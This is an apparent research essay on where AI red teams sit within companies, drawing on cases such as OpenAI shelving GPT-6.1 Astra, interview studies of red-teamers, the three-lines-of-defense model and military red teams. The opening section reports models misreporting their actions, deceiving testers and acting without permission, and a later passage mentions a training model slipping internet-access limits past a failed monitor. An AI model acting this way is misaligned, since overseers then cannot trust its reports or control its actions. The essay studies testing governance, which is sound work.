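OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. It also did work it did not have permission to do, without asking first.

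Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to giving up early on long jobs, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". The two changes are probably related, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles will sometimes bypass one that a person put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, told the Journal that the balance was hard to strike.

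Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. That suggests OpenAI used the predecessor's results as a pass mark. This is practical because people can disagree about how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms, but it is hard to defend releasing a model that deceives more than the one it replaces.

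This is the only one of the eight cases in which known test results stopped a finished model from reaching the public. After the sycophancy mistake, OpenAI had listed deception and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and this model's faults fit that list. In April 2025, OpenAI had given good user metrics more weight than testers' impressions, but seventeen months later it held back a more capable model because of measured faults, even though customers would have wanted the improvement.

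Stopping the release was easier than it looks, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports a spokesperson's statement that more models would follow soon. A company with newer products already on sale can hold one back more easily than a company whose rival has just overtaken it. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny and about to host its annual developer conference, so it had something to gain from announcing restraint.

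Jain explained the decision, but the reports don't establish that she made it. She may have had the power to refuse, or she may have recommended a stop that Altman or the research leadership accepted. Critics of OpenAI's July merger had warned that safety staff under a research executive would lose leverage over launches. This case counts against the strongest version of that warning, but it can't show what would happen with a model the company badly needs.

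### David Robinson's complaint about launch pressure

On October 3, five days after OpenAI confirmed that decision, David Robinson published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his charge that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary.

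Reports differ on Robinson's job. Mint says he led the Safety Systems team from 2024. *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, says he was in charge of transparency within the safety team. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says he wrote the launch reports. Globes is probably closest. Johannes Heidecke headed Safety Systems as a whole from 2024 until July 2026, so Robinson most likely led a smaller team inside it. Mint also says his work was developing and sharing system cards, which fits that reading.

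Robinson's exact title affects how much weight his testimony deserves. Someone who supervises system cards sees the test results for each launch and knows how late they arrive, but may not attend the meeting where leadership decides. According to Globes, Robinson also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he was criticizing a system he had helped design.

He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this method guarantees some failures, and that they get more dangerous as models improve. One of his examples was an incident after the Hugging Face attack, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it was supposed to do. He wanted AI companies to copy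 nuclear plants and airports, where layers of backup keep a single error from becoming a disaster. He did not think new rules alone would be enough.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down, and GPT-6.1 Astra was a good recent example. But the reply only partly answers the complaint, because a company can stop one bad model and still give its testers too little time on later ones. Neither The Indian Express nor Globes reports that Robinson named a launch in which managers overruled a finding, so his essay is better evidence of constant pressure than of suppressed results.

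### Stops that no test result caused

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused several times, but only some of those pauses are evidence about red-teaming. A test finding gives testers influence when somebody acts on it before harm occurs. An accident forces a response whether or not the testers have influence, and leaders can also slow down for reasons unrelated to a particular result.

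Anthropic's postponed training run is the clearest example of a leadership decision. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company would begin training its next frontier model in January instead of November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said the company was not responding to a safety or security incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. The company wanted at least six more weeks to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

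Testing may still have had some effect. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a count that high gives executives a reason to raise their standards. But he ruled out an incident and didn't tie the delay to any one of those issues. The postponement also held up the start of training, so a red team had no finished model to test.

Anthropic also announced an experiment with an automatic pause. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that improves later ones. The pause doesn't depend on anyone finding a fault, so testers would have time to work without having to justify a delay. The Preparedness team didn't have that time with GPT-4o.

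OpenAI had several reasons for its summer pauses. It stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, mainly to secure its research systems. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28, and by then Astra's test results had given it more reason to wait. Andrew Freedman, the head of the nonprofit Fathom, suggested another motive in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff can influence a launch by threatening to resign as well as by reporting what they find.

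The table sorts the stops and restrictions by what set them off.

| Stop or restriction | What set it off | What it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini images of people, February 2024 | Public complaints | A feature already on sale or in use |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' complaints, after testers' doubts had failed to stop it | An update already in use |
| Claude Opus 4 protections, May 2025 | Test findings | Nothing; the model launched with stricter safeguards |
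| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Test findings, soon after the attack | Parts of development and release, then access to advanced cyber work |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns of unknown origin | A launch |
| OpenAI's pause on tool use, September 2026 | An agent that got past network restrictions | Training, tests and other use of its most capable models |
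| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test findings | The public release |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A decision by leadership | The start of training |

### Findings that leave no trace

All these cases became public because of something unusual: users posted embarrassing pictures, an employee talked to a reporter, or a company decided to announce its own restraint. Most findings never become public. A tester reports a flaw, and either an engineer fixes it before the product ships, or a manager sets it aside and no harm is ever traced to that decision.

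A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose red-teamers at each of two companies make 100 serious findings in a year. At the first company, product teams quietly fix 80, managers ignore 17, and the other three delay launches. At the second, product teams quietly fix 20, managers ignore 77, and the other three delay launches. At both companies, five of the ignored findings later cause a public scandal, and the company announces all three delays. Outsiders see the same eight cases at each company, so they can't tell that one ignored 17 percent of its findings and the other 77 percent.

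Leaks and scandals mostly reveal cases in which testers lost, while companies tend to announce cases in which testers won. These biases don't reliably cancel out in the known cases, because the balance depends on how many employees are willing to talk and how much a company wants to look careful. OpenAI's rule change of May 2025 and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that red-teamers gained power between 2022 and 2026, but developers also had stronger reasons to publicize a pause by 2026, so the later cases alone don't establish this.

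Even the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra might have gone unnoticed. It drew attention because the model had a name and a launch month, and because Jain discussed it with a national newspaper. If its tests had gone badly six months earlier, when it was one of many experimental versions, OpenAI could have retrained it and released the result under the same name. That would arguably have been a better outcome for the testers, but outsiders would have had no case to study.

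System cards include some of the missing cases. Anthropic described a finding that led to a repair in its account of Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described one that didn't stop the release in its account of Astra's ability to hide its reasoning. But both companies chose which findings to publish. A fairer measure would be the number of serious findings before each launch, and how many of them the developer fixed, accepted or postponed. None of the five companies appears to have published these numbers.

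## What studies of red teams say about placement

AI companies don't publish how many red-team findings they fix or ignore, so outsiders can't directly check whether testers do better under research, policy or security. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who test AI systems, from corporate risk management, and from armed forces that have put red teams in several positions. None of it compares departments at an AI developer, but it shows what testers need protection from and what they lose by being far from the work.

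### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues studied red-teaming as a job inside organizations. They found their first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. Participants needed experience with harmful AI output and had to work on risks to users, so the researchers excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

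Ten of the 17 participants worked for technology companies, five for universities, and two for government bodies and universities together. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Reported team sizes ranged from four to 50 people. Some participants tested full time, while others were engineers who also red-teamed. The products they tested included ones for online shopping, school education and psychological therapy.

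Eleven participants said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework. Ren and colleagues describe three ways organizations then weaken the testing.

"Organizational resistance" means refusing to make the changes that a finding calls for. One team got into a weather-forecasting system through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI, and produced fake reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might work as promotion on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

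"Organizational inertia" means that testers find little wrong with an unsafe system because habits inside the organization discourage a hard search. One participant explained that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults along the same lines, fell into the defenders' traps and became less creative. In another case, a manager told testers to skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed it.

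The researchers use the term "organizational mediocracy" for fixing only the worst faults so that the company stays out of trouble. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that being the safest would give customers a worse experience.

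These accounts are good evidence that such pressures exist, but not of how common they are, because people who recommend one another for a study may have had similar experiences. Most participants were also young and new to the job. A specialist at Google DeepMind or Anthropic probably has more standing and computing power. The same e-commerce engineer thought that Microsoft's leading position let it strongly emphasize security, whereas companies trying to catch up mostly wanted to avoid mistakes.

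Resistance probably carries over best to the five companies, because it comes from launch dates and money already spent. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o is an example. Inertia could affect any red team that works closely with developers. Mediocracy carries over less easily, because some of the Chinese testers worked from official lists of forbidden words, including one of four to five thousand terms, and because a company that has made public promises about safety has more to lose by coming second to last. Still, staff anywhere can be tempted to do just enough to stay under a written threshold.

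Ren and colleagues recorded each participant's type of employer and team size, but not whether the participant reported to the head of research, policy or security. They recommend involving red-teamers throughout development, which a developer could do no matter which department the red-teamers work in.

### Launch pressure, metrics and reorganizations

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. It concluded that red-teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development than when it examines a finished one, according to *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, a funder of Data & Society. This agrees with what the Chinese testers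 reported, but both studies rest on interviews and observation, and neither measured the effect of testing earlier.

Singh and colleagues also want red teams to involve the public. Ren and colleagues think this helps the testers in practice, because outside groups are often freer to speak up than employees and can add weight to what a red team says. A team with a weak position in the company might therefore gain some influence from allies outside it.

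*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* looks at how practitioners build the sets of hostile prompts they use to test language models. Their ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of a conversation, the type of interaction and the particular user. A new reporting line wouldn't correct this by itself, because even a team completely independent of the developers can miss a fault if its tests leave out the users who would run into it.

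Some of these problems are older than red-teaming of chatbots. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), as summarized by Ren and colleagues, identified three difficulties for people who work on responsible AI. They struggle to prioritize ethics when a launch is near and to quantify it at companies that manage by metrics. Reorganizations also break up their working relationships, and the company loses knowledge of past decisions. As a result, raising a concern becomes a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalized backgrounds.

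OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a clear example of the trouble with metrics, because the numbers were good and testers had only an impression that something was wrong. Reorganization also disrupts testing. OpenAI's outside testers lost the policy team that had started their program, and the Preparedness team went through several heads in under three years. Even when a move puts testers in a more suitable department, they have to find out again which engineer will respond when they report a fault.

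A red team's relationships with product teams matter most where the product teams make the fixes, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe at Microsoft. Whether a problem gets fixed then depends on the goodwill and schedule of people who don't report to the red team's boss.

### The three lines of defense

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. The first line is the people who build a product and manage its risks. The second line helps them, but also monitors and challenges how they handle risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. Executives run the first two lines, whereas the auditors are supposed to be independent of those executives.

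Schuett puts an AI company's researchers and product developers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer, in the first line. Risk managers and lawyers usually belong to the second. Red-teaming has no fixed place. Developers may attack their own system to find its weaknesses, risk specialists may advise them on how to do it, and auditors may hire a red team to check for anything the others missed.

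Three of the teams at the five companies would fit the model as follows:

- a. OpenAI's Safety Systems department has been under the vice president of research and safety since July 2026. It challenges the developers' work, which is a second-line job, but its superiors are first-line executives because they also answer for building the models.
- b. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which grew up under policy and still reports to Jack Clark, is closer to the second line, since it tests models that other people build. Schuett would have doubts about this. He observes that safety and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk, and he thinks companies should arguably avoid giving them that duty.
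- c. Microsoft's AI Red Team began in security and tests products that other teams build and repair, so it also does second-line work. A security team that attacked defenses it ran itself would be in the first line.

No published account describes any of these teams as reporting to a board, so none of them belongs in the third line. METR and Apollo Research resemble what the model calls external assurance providers. Schuett warns that outsiders may lack context, may not get sensitive information and often see only a snapshot. Spending months inside a company should give them more context and more than a snapshot, but the company still decides what to withhold.

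The model is popular, but there is little proof that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The best evidence covers only internal audit. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but the survey was small and measured only perceptions.

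Critics' objections to the model apply directly to red teams. People who are supposed to challenge a business can grow too close to those who profit from it, or lack the skill to question them. They may also not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. When three groups are responsible for a risk, each may assume another has dealt with it.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that these companies should strengthen the third line, though he concedes that auditors add friction and that senior management can capture them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical choices, such as how much technical information auditors should see, whether to hire them from outside and how often they should report. Auditors could help a red team without attacking a model themselves,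 by checking how many of the team's serious findings managers had fixed, accepted or lost track of, and telling the board.

### Armed forces try several positions

Military red teams usually test plans or assumptions rather than computer systems, but they too have to tell powerful people that their work is flawed. A 2016 note from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommends that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff. It also recommends that different people approve the two groups' work, even when both study the same problem. The note, which isn't binding, also calls for red teams to be independent of the main planners.

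The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) replaced a guide about independent red teams. It mainly teaches a "red team mindset", meaning that planners routinely question their own assumptions. The ministry made this change because formal teams take time to set up, are often hard to staff, and may be too slow when events move fast. For complex problems, the ministry still preferred a separate team.

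*MEB and MEB Red Teams; Required Conditions and Placement Options* (Rega, 2013) comes closest to the comparison that AI companies lack. Rega, a US Marine Corps major, compared four red teams in different positions and a fifth arrangement that NATO was planning. He rated how much each organization used its team in planning, how much contact the team had with other staff, and how independent it was.

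| Position of the red team | Example | Use in planning | Contact with staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly under the commander | Marine aircraft wing, Iraq, 2004–2005 | High | Moderate | High |
| Among the planners | Regional command, southwest Afghanistan, 2011–2012 | Moderate | High | Low |
| Under the chief of staff | Marine aircraft wing, Afghanistan, 2011 | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
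| Under the intelligence officer | International headquarters, Afghanistan, 2011–2012 | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Temporary members from the staff | NATO, planned | Moderate | High | Low |

Rega judged the team under the commander to be the most effective. It had 15 members with varied expertise and briefed Major General James Amos every day. Amos told the team to speak up when something made no sense and to offer alternatives. However, Rega expected the arrangement to work less well under a less enthusiastic general.

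The red team placed among the planners was three levels below its commander. It arrived late, and at first the staff treated it as a threat. Over time it joined the planning meetings and could question ideas before anyone grew attached to them. But criticism of the command's deepest assumptions had to pass through several layers of officers, any of whom could soften it.

Rega thinks a red team should offer its criticism at the lowest level that can use it, and go to the top only when that fails. He disagrees with the common view that a red team needs full access to the commander. His study is limited because it was a master's paper, the ratings are his own judgments, and he had served on the planners' team himself. The ratings measure influence on thinking, so they don't show whether any plan turned out better.

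Support in official doctrine doesn't guarantee that red teams last. According to War on the Rocks, a defense and security publication, the US Army closed its red-team school in 2021 without naming a successor, even though joint doctrine still encouraged commanders to use red teams.

### Separation and the power to stop a launch

People who want separate red teams often claim that separation gives testers more power to stop a launch. Suppose a tester finds a serious fault a week before release, and her manager is also responsible for the release date. He can lower the severity rating, ask for another round of tests or simply not pass the finding on, and he decides on her next promotion. If she works for someone else, the finding keeps its original rating, and someone of similar rank to the person who wants to launch can argue for it. The separate approval chains in the US military note serve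 this purpose, and the bosses in China who wanted the defenders to win show that the danger is real.

Yet the tester whose boss hinted at letting the defenders win and the one who broke into the weather system both worked for outsourcing firms. They were more separate from the developers than any red team inside the five companies, but that separation didn't protect them, presumably because their employers needed to keep clients happy. A separate team has no power over a launch unless a rule or a senior executive provides it, as a general's backing did for the Marine team in Iraq.

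The known launches don't support separation either. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, then in the policy department, changed the terms of Claude Opus 4's release, but it could do so because a written policy tied stricter protections to the team's test results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after putting its safety teams under research, though it could do without releasing that model.

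On this evidence, separation probably makes it harder for a manager to water down a finding before it reaches the person who decides. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that separation gives testers more power to stop the launch.

### Embedding and the chance to be heard early

The rival claim is that developers hear from embedded testers earlier, while faults are still easy to fix. Mark Chen's July memo at OpenAI relied on this claim, which has more evidence behind it. Ren and colleagues found that late testing was common and made managers resist the results. Rega saw planners accept criticism more easily while their ideas were still forming. *Maximize Your Returns*, an article from the US Army War College, similarly argues that limiting trained red teams to a few brief moments of planning reduces what they can contribute.

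The best objection to embedding testers is that they may be heard early but have less to report, because they are close to the developers. The Chinese participant who described testers thinking like the developers was talking about this problem. Being inside the organization doesn't guarantee early involvement either. In Ren and colleagues' sample of 17, 11 people reported late testing. Only eight of the 17 were university researchers, outside experts or contractors, so at least three of the 11 must have been working on their own employer's systems.

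Rega's case from the international headquarters in Afghanistan is a sharper counterexample. That red team sat inside the intelligence department but showed its work only to selected people, had little contact with the rest of the staff, and never learned how the organization used its finished products. By contrast, the independent team in Iraq spoke to its commander every day. A separate red team can be heard early if someone senior insists on it. An AI company could arrange this by requiring developers to hand over each model at fixed points during training, though this would take more of the developers' time and give more people access to unreleased models.

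A company may also hear a warning early and not act on it. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update even though its Model Behavior team had raised doubts beforehand. The evidence therefore suggests that embedded testers can raise problems earlier, mainly because they have easier access to unfinished work, but it doesn't show that they get more faults fixed.

### A comparison that could decide between them

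Counting stopped launches would give the wrong answer about where to place a red team. Suppose an embedded team and a separate team each find the same 20 serious faults in a model. The embedded team finds them three months before release, and developers fix 18 without delaying the launch. The separate team finds them in the final week and forces a postponement, but developers fix only five and release the model with the other 15. Only the separate team stopped a launch, but users are better off with the embedded team's model.

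A fair comparison would follow each serious finding from the day testers got the model until its release. It would record when they reported the fault, who heard about it, whether anyone changed its severity rating, and whether the developers fixed it. People who didn't know which department made the finding would judge its severity. Researchers could then compare a company before and after a reorganization, such as OpenAI's in July 2026, with a developer that left its teams alone over the same period. They would need several such cases, because OpenAI also changed its security and its launch rules that summer.

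Outside ratings of the companies' internal governance could supply some of this if they measured what happens to findings. A score for having a safety committee or a published framework would show that a route to senior managers exists, but not how many findings reach them or arrive in time.

An experiment could answer part of the question sooner. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team has already deliberately trained models with hidden faults. A company could give copies of such a model to an embedded team and a separate one, with equal computing power and time, and compare the faults they found and how they rated them. The test would show whether closeness to developers narrows a team's search. It couldn't show how executives would act on the results, because the company wouldn't lose money by delaying a model it never meant to sell.
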